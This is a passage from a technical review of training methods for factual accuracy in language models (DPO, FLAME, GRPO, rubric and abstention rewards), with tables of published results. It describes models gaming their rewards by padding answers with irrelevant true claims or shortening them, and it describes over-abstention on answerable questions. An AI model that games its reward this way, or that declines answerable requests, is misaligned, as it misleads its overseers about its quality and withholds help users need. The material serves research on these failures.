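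$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big),$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

This formula does not identify what made the preferred answer better, so if the more accurate answers also tend to be shorter, the model learns to be brief as well as accurate.

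In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO to make small Llama models more accurate. The models wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. Tian and colleagues scored every response and, in every possible pair of responses to the same prompt, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred.

They tried two kinds of score. The first was the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, as in FActScore. The second needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. As described, this score does not depend on whether the most common answer matches the claim. If all 20 answers were "the cello", the claim that Yo-Yo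 Ma plays the flute would get the highest possible score.

The results for Llama-2 7B, in average claims per answer, were:

| Training | Biographies: true / false | Medical answers: true / false |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| DPO, scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| DPO, scored by agreement | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

With Wikipedia as the reference, training produced more true claims and fewer false ones, so the gain didn't come from saying less. Human checkers confirmed the improvement for the older Llama-1 model, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions.

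The trained models wrote less fluently, however. They used simpler sentences, dropped casual phrases, and sometimes presented the facts of a person's life out of order. GPT-4 rated the Llama-2 model's answers as less conversational than before training in 21 of 32 cases, and the Llama-1 model's in 31 of 40.

### FLAME and the source of the better answer

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested whether the more accurate answers a model writes with the help of retrieved passages make better training examples. They had Llama-2 7B write biographies with and without passages, trained it on the results, and tested it without passages.

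| Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, no passages | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before fine-tuning, with passages | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating its own answers | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating answers written with passages | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, ranked by accuracy | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring answers written with passages | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The last model learned to prefer answers that were more accurate than its own, but it made far more false claims than the others. It apparently learned to write in as much detail as those answers without learning the facts behind them. A hotel could expect something similar if it trained its assistant on replies written from a page of information and then ran the assistant without that page.

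Lin and colleagues also found that ordinary training for helpfulness makes answers longer and less accurate. For Llama-2 70B, DPO on helpfulness pairs raised true claims per biography from 21.1 to 24.6, but it also raised false ones from 26.8 to 35.0. DPO on accuracy pairs alone reduced both, to 19.8 and 23.9. On general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the accuracy-trained model's answers to those of the helpfulness-trained model in only 40.8% of comparisons.

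Their full method, FLAME, first sorts instructions by whether they need factual answers, as "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. In the supervised stage, the model imitates its own earlier answers to factual instructions and human answers to the rest. In the DPO stage, it learns from pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness for all instructions, and also from pairs ranked by accuracy for the factual ones. Lin and colleagues discard accuracy-ranked pairs in which one answer is much more helpful than the other.

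FLAME's biographies contained more true claims and fewer false ones than those from standard training, though false claims still outnumbered true ones, 28.5 to 25.9 on average. FLAME also improved on both counts on two other sets of factual questions, and its win rate against the standard model was 51.2%. The model also seems to have given more detail when it knew more. In one published example, it wrote a fairly short biography for an obscure name and a detailed one for a famous name.

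Later tests of FLAME were less favourable. When Becker and colleagues reproduced its supervised stage with Qwen3-4B, 34% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 36% after ordinary supervised training. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which reran several published methods, found no benchmark on which FLAME beat the model it started from.

Becker and colleagues had more success removing individual claims from human-written training replies. One existing method, UNIT, removes claims that the model gives a low probability. Over 500 biographies, it left the number of supported claims almost unchanged (5,043, against 5,061 for ordinary training) and cut unsupported ones from roughly 9,000 to 6,100. Becker and colleagues' own method asks the model several questions about each claim and keeps the claim if the model recalls it consistently. This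 cut unsupported claims to about 2,000, but supported ones fell to 2,561. The model declined to write half of the biographies, though those it wrote still had about ten supported claims each.

### Scoring new answers during training

The pairs in DPO usually come from the model as it was before training. As the model changes, it can develop faults that the old pairs don't contain. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new answers throughout training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for mathematics. Chen and colleagues at Meta applied GRPO to long factual answers in an August 2025 study, revised in July 2026.

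For each question $x$, the model writes a group of $N$ answers, and each answer $y^i$ gets a reward $\mathcal{R}(y^i)$. Its advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average:

$$A_i = \mathcal{R}(y^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{R}(y^j).$$

Training then makes the words of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, by minimising

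$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \sum_t \min\Big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big)\right].$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of the answer's $t$-th word divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip removes the benefit of pushing this ratio further than $\varepsilon$ from 1, which keeps each update small. The formula omits a term that penalises drift from a reference model.

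The original version also divides each answer's sum by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this division as a source of bias. It makes the penalty per word smaller for a long bad answer than for a short one, so bad answers can grow longer during training. Chen and colleagues use a version without this division.

### The three-part reward

Chen and colleagues give a reward of −1 to answers that don't follow the required format of reasoning first and answer second. For all others, the reward is

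$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}],$$

where, as before, $F$ of the answer's $T$ claims are supported. The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, so that an answer with no claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second pays for detail, with each extra claim worth less than the last. For the third, the starting model writes its own answer to the question and judges whether the new one is better. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count.

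They count claims with VeriScore, which normally takes about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 graphics processors.

The five hotel replies show how the reward works with the page, instead of web search, as the evidence. Suppose the full reply is the only one the judge prefers to its own.

| Reply | Precision term only | With $\mu = 0.1$ | With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ | Advantage with $\mu = 0.1$ |
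|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.88 | +0.31 |
| Copied | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.89 | +0.30 |
| Thin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | +0.05 |
| Declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Invented | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.20 |

The copied reply scores higher than the full one on precision alone because it also contains the weekday hours, a third true claim that the guest doesn't need. The relevance bonus puts the full reply narrowly ahead, and a large bonus for detail reverses the order again. The declining reply always scores lowest, even below the invented one, so this reward does little to train a model to say that it doesn't have an answer.

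### What the Meta model gained

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Another model wrote 7,000 factual training questions, such as how credit card interest works. The Llama model answered 3,000 of them ten times each, with reasoning, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each question. They used the other 4,000 questions for DPO or GRPO.

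Each DPO pair contained a more precise and a less precise answer of nearly equal length, to keep the model from learning to write shorter answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) later used the same precaution for one of its comparison models. For GRPO, the model wrote four answers per question, and the main version of the reward had $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$.

The results, averaged over six test sets, were:

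| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised training | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Supervised training made the answers more precise but removed about a quarter of the supported claims. DPO restored the detail and raised precision further, but GPT-4o judged the starting model's answers better in most comparisons. GRPO matched DPO's precision, gave more supported claims and won more than half of its comparisons with the starting model. Unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8, so on these measures the model became more accurate without becoming brief or less helpful.

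GRPO's advantage over DPO comes partly from the reward. The DPO pairs reflected only precision, while the GRPO reward also included a bonus for relevance. When Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with the precision term alone, the win rate was 43.5%. Scoring new answers during training therefore seems to account for about 6 points of the 17-point gap between the two methods, and the relevance bonus for the other 11. DPO might also have done better with a check on helpfulness like FLAME's.

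The gains varied between the test sets. *LongFact* contains questions about specific objects and concepts, *FAVA* contains questions that need detailed factual answers, and *AlpacaFact* and *FactBench-Hard* contain requests from real users. *Biography* consists of requests for the life stories of 183 people. *Factory-Hard* contains human-checked questions that were difficult even for leading models.

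| Test set | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

Chen and colleagues report a 23% increase in supported claims. The six figures for the starting model average 24.1 rather than the published 23.5, which would make the increase about 20%. Detail hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA. It rose most on Factory-Hard, where the trained model also had its lowest win rate. Some of the added claims there may have been true but not very useful.

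A published pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York shows the change in style. The starting model gave many exact figures and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital. The trained model named no staff and gave fewer figures. It also added safe remarks, for example that the hospital is easy to reach because it is in Manhattan.

### True claims that don't answer the question

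In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work weren't readily available, then offered a long list of correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer scored well on both precision and detail, but only its first sentence was about Wildes.

To see which parts of the reward encourage this, they trained the model with different combinations:

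| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
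| All three, more for detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision alone can lead to short answers, but here it increased the number of supported claims. The extra 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. An answer whose only claim is true scores 0.5, while one with nine claims, all true, scores 0.9. The reward therefore encourages the model to keep adding safe claims, and the lower win rate suggests that some of them were irrelevant.

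Paying for detail as well produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Judged only by its claims, this model would look like a great success. When Chen and colleagues read its answers, they found that it had inflated both scores with general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. (The detail payment was tiny. At this weight, going from 10 supported claims to 40 adds only 0.013 to the reward, so some of the difference between the two runs may be due to chance.)

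The relevance bonus brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. Adding the small bonus for detail then raised the number of supported claims by about four and lowered precision by one point, with a win rate of 51.8%. Chen and colleagues regard both settings as reasonable. With the larger bonus for detail, going from 10 to 40 supported claims adds 0.13 to the reward, more than the whole relevance bonus. The win rate dropped below 50% again in this setting.

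Chen and colleagues did not have people judge the answers, citing the cost. They used different models for training and testing, and the final tests used GPT-4o as the judge and the original version of VeriScore. But they counted claims the same way in both, so the trained model could have benefited from weaknesses in that method.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* looked for one such weakness by counting filler, or supported but irrelevant claims. It found filler in about two fifths of the long answers from each method that writes at length. It also tested FactGRPO, a reward that combines factuality and relevance terms like those in the Meta study. Biographies with more filler received a higher reward because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term.

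## 2025–2026: rewarding answers for what they should contain

A model can raise its count of true claims by adding filler. Filler doesn't help under a stricter reward, which is 1 if every sentence in the answer is supported and 0 otherwise. But this reward favours short answers, as the scoring of FACTS Grounding does. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a five-sentence answer passes 77% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer only 36%.

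Now add a checklist of ten points that a good answer needs, and suppose the short answer covers three of them and the long one nine. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, give 0.8 for covering all the required points and keep the other 0.2 for optional extras. The short answer then scores 0.24 for coverage and the long one 0.72. With equal weights for support and coverage, the expected rewards are

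$$\text{short: } 0.5 \times 0.77 + 0.5 \times 0.24 \approx 0.51, \qquad \text{long: } 0.5 \times 0.36 + 0.5 \times 0.72 = 0.54.$$

The long answer now wins, though narrowly.

This calculation treats every sentence as equally risky. A model that can tell which of its claims are likely to be wrong can do better by dropping only those. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports this outcome for Qwen3-8B, which wrote biographies from memory and was trained with an all-or-nothing reward and no checklist. Training cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The model's win rate on general requests was also nearly unchanged, at 53.9% compared with 54.7%, while a reward based on the share of supported claims lowered it to 42.2%.

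Two features of the method probably helped. The reward penalises only contradictions with retrieved web pages, not claims that the pages don't mention. Training also penalises drift from the starting model. When the researchers weakened that penalty, the answers became short and uninformative, as expected from the arithmetic.

### A checklist of what the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used checklists to train models that answer from memory. They wanted a model to state more of what it knows and less of what it doesn't. They prepared the checklists before training:

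1. The base model, which has had no training in following instructions, answers each of about 13,000 questions eight times.
2. Other models split the answers into claims and check them against Wikipedia, as in FActScore.
3. The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor points, become the checklist for that question. It has about 11 items on average.

During training, a checking model marks each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. If $a$, $b$ and $m$ are the three counts, then

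$$\text{recall} = \frac{a}{a+b+m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

An answer that gets six of eleven items right, contradicts one and omits four has a recall of 55% and a precision of 86%.

To judge claims in an answer that aren't on the checklist, Li and colleagues trained a truthfulness reward model on the claims that Wikipedia had supported or refuted. The model scores every claim in the answer from 0 to 1 without looking anything up, and the reward uses the average. The 14-billion-weight version classified 83% of claims correctly on a balanced test set. Because all the searching happened in advance, a training step took 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 seconds for a reward based on FActScore.

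Li and colleagues tried several weightings of recall, precision and truthfulness, plus small terms for general quality, format and length. The first two columns of results below come from questions about Wikipedia articles. Recall@32 is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The win rates are against the base model on two other test sets.

| Weights: recall, precision, truthfulness | Recall@32 | Precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
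|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.66 | 44% | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.68 | 42% | 95% | 82% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.68 | 55% | 95% | 66% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.43 | 68% | 49% | 23% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.37 | 72% | 37% | 15% |

Training for truthfulness alone made the answers much more accurate but much less detailed, while training on the checklist alone kept the detail but didn't improve accuracy. Training on both raised precision by 12 points without reducing the number of supported claims, so the gain didn't come from shorter answers.

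The win rates are less impressive than they look because the opponent was a base model prompted with ten examples. They also provide little evidence about fluency, since the judge ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness. Like VeriScore's recall, Recall@32 measures informativeness, not content coverage.

A simpler reward, based on precision and the number of claims, did nearly as well as the checklist reward. In experiments that started from a model already trained to reason, the simpler reward raised Recall@64 on LongFact from 0.40 to 0.65, and the checklist reward raised it to 0.67. The checklist reward also gave slightly higher precision (78% against 76%) and a higher win rate (79% against 70%).

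The checklists contain only facts the base model produced in eight attempts, so they can't reward a fact that the reader needs but the model never mentioned. If a hotel assistant has the breakfast page in its input, the checklist could instead come from the guest's question and that page.

### Rubrics written for each question

Wang and colleagues built such lists, which they call rubrics. Only half of their 4,000 training prompts came with a document to answer from, so their work covers both faithfulness and factuality. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a list of key points for every prompt, and a third model merged the two drafts. It kept every distinct point, up to 25, and marked a point as required if either draft did.

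If an answer covers $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\, r_c/r_t & \text{if a required point is missing,} \\ 0.8 & \text{if none is missing and there are no optional points,} \\ 0.8 + 0.2\, o_c/o_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Grounding, $G$, is 1 if a judge model finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rubric for the hotel guest's question requires the Sunday hours and the extra charge, and lists the weekday hours as optional. If the judge accepts that a separate price means breakfast isn't included, the five replies score as follows.

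| Reply | $G$ | $C$ | $0.5G + 0.5C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Copied | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thin | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Declining | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Invented | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Grounding alone doesn't distinguish between the first four replies. Adding coverage ranks the two useful ones higher, but the copied reply scores higher than the full one because the copied reply happens to include the optional point. Neither grounding nor coverage measures how well a reply reads.

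Wang and colleagues compared five rewards. In their formulas, $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's answer.

| Name | Reward |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | $G$ |
| Proxy | $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1R$ |
| Additive | $0.5G + 0.5C$ |
| Balanced | $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R$ |
| Rubric only | $C$ |

The proxy reward adapts the Meta study's three-part reward, with $G$ in place of factual precision. With grounding alone, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so the researchers had to add a penalty for very short answers.

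They trained two models with GRPO and tested them on four sets of requests, including FACTS Grounding, and on two kinds of task unlike the training data, context learning and creative writing. The context tasks come from *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether a model can learn something new from a supplied text and apply it. The writing score is the share of creative-writing prompts on which a judge preferred the model's text to a fixed rival's.

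| Model and reward | Grounding | Coverage | Writing | Context tasks | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.208 | 0.126 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 11.7 |
| Proxy | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.206 | 0.131 | 19.9 |
| Additive | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.180 | 0.135 | 23.0 |
| Balanced | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.292 | 0.136 | 24.9 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.376 | 0.159 | 36.0 |
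| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B**, untrained | 0.206 | 0.364 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 8.6 |
| Proxy | 0.496 | 0.223 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 8.9 |
| Additive | 0.499 | 0.457 | 0.028 | 0.075 | 17.3 |
| Balanced | 0.382 | 0.461 | 0.058 | 0.095 | 17.8 |
| Rubric only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 0.056 | 0.092 | 34.5 |

Training Qwen on grounding alone nearly doubled its share of fully grounded answers but lowered coverage by an eighth of the scale. The balanced reward improved both measures, but its gain in grounding was about 70% smaller.

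The trade-off was much smaller for the larger model. With the additive reward, it kept nearly all the gain in grounding (0.499 against 0.512), and its coverage was 0.457 instead of 0.163. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on the model as well as the reward. Wang and colleagues recommend the balanced reward because it was the only one that improved grounding, context tasks and writing for both models, but someone who cares only about grounded answers would do better with the additive reward on the 8B model.

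### Checking the coverage figures

The main coverage figures in the paper's table cannot be gated by grounding, although the text describes them that way. Under such a gate, an answer with any unsupported sentence would count as zero, so average coverage could never exceed the share of fully grounded answers. Yet Qwen trained on rubrics alone has a coverage of 0.546 and a grounding score of 0.097. The figures must include points from answers that also contain unsupported sentences, and perhaps some points that the answers got wrong.

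Qwen's average loss of coverage under the grounding-only reward is also concentrated in biographies written from memory, which account for about 0.09 of the 0.125 drop. On these, the untrained model scores 0.39 for coverage, while all five trained versions score below 0.05, including the one trained only to cover more. The untrained 8B model also scores about 0.05. The 0.39 therefore looks like an error or the result of a different set-up.

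FACTS Grounding gives a clearer picture for systems that answer from a text. These are its results, averaged over the two judge models:

| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: coverage | 8B: grounding | 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Grounding only | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Proxy | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Additive | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
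| Balanced | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Rubric only | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

Here the additive and balanced rewards improved both grounding and coverage for both models. On the 8B model, the additive reward matched the grounding-only reward on grounding (with 256 requests per test, the two-point difference could be chance) and scored 31 points higher on coverage. On Qwen, the additive reward scored 20 points lower on grounding than the grounding-only reward.

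Part of Qwen's loss may come from the reward's additive form. Once an answer contains one unsupported sentence, $G$ is 0 and further errors can't lower it. Riskier sentences therefore become worth adding as an answer gets longer. In the example with ten required points, a sentence that covers a new point is worth adding to the five-sentence answer if it has at least a 90% chance of being supported, while the threshold for the twenty-sentence answer is 78%.

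The evidence for these gains also comes only from model judges. The main tests used the same judging instructions as training, and the same process produced the rubrics for both, so the trained models may have learned what this kind of judge accepts. Nobody asked people whether the longer answers were more useful or more pleasant to read.

### Paying for coverage alone

Poor grounding is common in models trained only on rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rubric scores as the only reward. Three leading models then compared its medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

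On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. One possible explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what an answer about a drug should mention than to list every way it could mislead.

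A weak judge makes the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the rubric points that the model had newly learned to satisfy, according to the training judge. When that judge was GPT-4o-mini, the share of these points that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement.

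Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added a penalty for padding. Each rubric point carries one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. If two sentences both give the weekend breakfast hours, each gets half. A judge model sets a threshold, and sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Recall, $Q$, is the weighted share of rubric points covered. The reward is

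$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,Q}{\beta^2 P + Q},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. If either quantity is close to zero, so is the reward, and a model can't make up for a padded answer by covering more points. The results on medical questions, with $\beta = 1$, were:

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length relative to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
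| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The combined reward kept about three quarters of the gain in coverage and made the answers more precise than before training. (The abstract gives the coverage reward's win rate as 10.6%, but that figure belongs to a different method.) The questions came without a source text, so a sentence counted as correct if the judge considered it true. For a hotel assistant, the same formula could instead count a sentence as correct if the page supports it.

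*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical dialogue system whose developers identified both ways of gaming a factuality penalty: padding an answer with trivial truths to dilute the errors, and shortening it to avoid the penalty. To prevent padding, they group claims with the same meaning and give more weight to those central to the answer. To prevent excessive caution, they phase the penalty in according to how well the answer does its job:

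$$\text{reward} = T - \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{T - 0.85}{0.2}\right) E,$$

where $T$ is the task score, $E$ is the weighted share of claims that are false or uncertain, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO. An answer with a task score below 0.75 pays almost no penalty, and one above 0.95 pays nearly all of it.

This protects a model that is still learning to give useful answers, but it also means that improving the rest of a partly false answer can lower its reward. If half of an answer's weighted claims are false, the reward is about 0.75 at a task score of 0.75 and only 0.45 at a task score of 0.95.

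### Harm to creative writing and unfamiliar tasks

Rewarding grounding alone also affected tasks that had little to do with it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen's win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, and the 8B model's from 4.6% to 1.6%. A story has no source to be faithful to, so the models had apparently learned a general caution. With the balanced reward, Qwen's win rate rose to 29.2%. The 8B model's rise to 5.8% is too small to mean much. (The paper's discussion gives different figures for the 8B model from those in its table, though the direction is the same.)

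Success on the context tasks fell as well, from 12.6% to 9.0% for Qwen and from 6.4% to 1.7% for the 8B model. This drop matters more for information-seeking dialogue because the tasks require a model to use a supplied text. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), they depend on knowledge absent from a model's original training data. Ten leading models solved only 17.2% of them on average in February 2026. *CL-bench* grades answers against rubrics, which gives models trained on rubrics an advantage, but that doesn't explain why the grounding-only models did worse than before training.

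The harm to writing may arise because creativity and hallucination share a mechanism. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence for this after testing whether disabling the parts of a model that matter for story writing also changes its factual answers, and whether creativity and hallucination correspond to similar directions in its internal representations. However, *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) found that some methods for reducing hallucination lower a model's ability to come up with varied ideas, while others raise it.

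Including creative writing in the training can also prevent the loss. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on summaries, questions with supplied texts, and 3,000 creative-writing prompts. The share of writing prompts fell from 95% of the examples at the start of training to 5% at the end. The reward includes a bonus for good writing only if a checking model finds no hallucination in the answer. Baichuan's developers did roughly the reverse, penalising hallucination only in answers that were otherwise good.

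For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with hallucinations on a question-answering test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, and the creative-writing score rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. The condition on the bonus may not explain these gains, because a plain weighted sum of the two rewards gave a higher writing score and slightly less hallucination on the same test, though it gave more hallucination in summaries. The checking model that supplied the training reward also produced the hallucination rates. When Yu and colleagues tested it on human-labelled answers to questions, it caught only 65% of those that contained hallucinations.

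## 2024–2026: teaching models when not to answer

Rewarding a model for supported and complete answers doesn't teach it what to do when its source lacks the answer, such as when a user asks about parking and the hotel's page doesn't mention it. Abstention training adds such questions to the training data and rewards the model for declining them. The model may then also decline questions that its source does answer, and this over-abstention lowers content coverage.

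An early method, R-Tuning (2024), trained models to flag questions they could not answer from their training data. Later work on questions that a supplied text does not answer is more relevant to information-seeking dialogue, though the main studies use single questions rather than conversations.

### The same question with and without the answer

A model can pass a test that only rewards declining, or one that only rewards answering, by doing the same thing every time. Running both tests only partly solves this if they use different questions, because a model may be able to tell which set a question comes from. In PFaithBench, the test set behind the comparison of 39 models, Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the question fixed and change only the accompanying text.

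One of their questions is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient passage gives the year, 1852, and the insufficient one is the same except that it doesn't mention Massachusetts or 1852.

The benchmark has four sets of questions. For 1,000 multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one passage, the researchers replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one. For 762 single-hop questions, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the answer, and two students discarded the rewrites that still supported the answer. The other two sets have 791 questions each, one with true passages and one with passages that contradict real-world facts. To answer the contradictory set faithfully, a model has to follow the passage instead of its own memory.

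Let $y^+$ be the reply to a question with the sufficient text and $y^-$ the reply with the insufficient one. A judge model labels each reply as correct (C), wrong (W) or "I don't know" (IDK). The two errors are then

$$\text{over-answering} = P(y^- \in \{\text{C}, \text{W}\}), \qquad \text{over-abstention} = P(y^+ = \text{IDK}).$$

Two further measures look at both replies together:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = P(y^+ \in \{\text{C}, \text{W}\},\ y^- = \text{IDK}), \qquad \text{strict accuracy} = P(y^+ = \text{C},\ y^- = \text{IDK}).$$

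A model that ignored the text and randomly declined half of all questions would make both types of error 50% of the time and have a decision accuracy of 25%. The best of the 39 models, Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning, has a decision accuracy of 74.7% and a strict accuracy of 64.4%.

According to the paper's text, 35 of the 39 models over-answer substantially more than they over-abstain, though its table of averages gives 34. The 39 include only 27 distinct models, because some are counted twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Across the six Qwen3 models, switching reasoning on raised over-answering from 33.7% to 59.7% and cut over-abstention from 14.5% to 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from training that rewards correct answers and treats an honest "I don't know" as a failure.

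Some of the unsupported answers were correct, though still unfaithful to the texts. When the texts were insufficient, the five Llama models answered 36.4% of the questions on average and got 14.7% right, apparently from memory.

### Training on matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained four small models with GRPO. When the text is insufficient, the model receives a reward of +1 for declining and −1 for answering. When the text is sufficient, it receives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for declining.

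It is easy to work out when this reward favours answering. Suppose the model puts the chance that the text is sufficient at $s$, and its chance of answering correctly from a sufficient text at $c$. Answering earns $sc - (1-s)$ on average, and declining earns $(1-s) - s$. Answering is better if

$$s > \frac{2}{3+c}.$$

If $c$ is 0.8, the threshold is 53%, so the reward favors answering when the text is a little more likely than not to be sufficient.

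The training examples came from the same multi-hop and single-hop sources as the test, and the model saw each question with both texts. On the multi-hop set, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers rose from 73.8% to 76.4% and its correct abstentions from 43.4% to 81.9%. Over-abstention rose from 6.5% to 10.6%. Correct answers and over-abstention could both rise because wrong answers to the answerable questions fell from 19.7% to 13.0%.

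Averaged over all four sets, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers | Over-abstention | Over-answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% → 73.9% | 8.7% → 11.7% | 48.7% → 13.8% |
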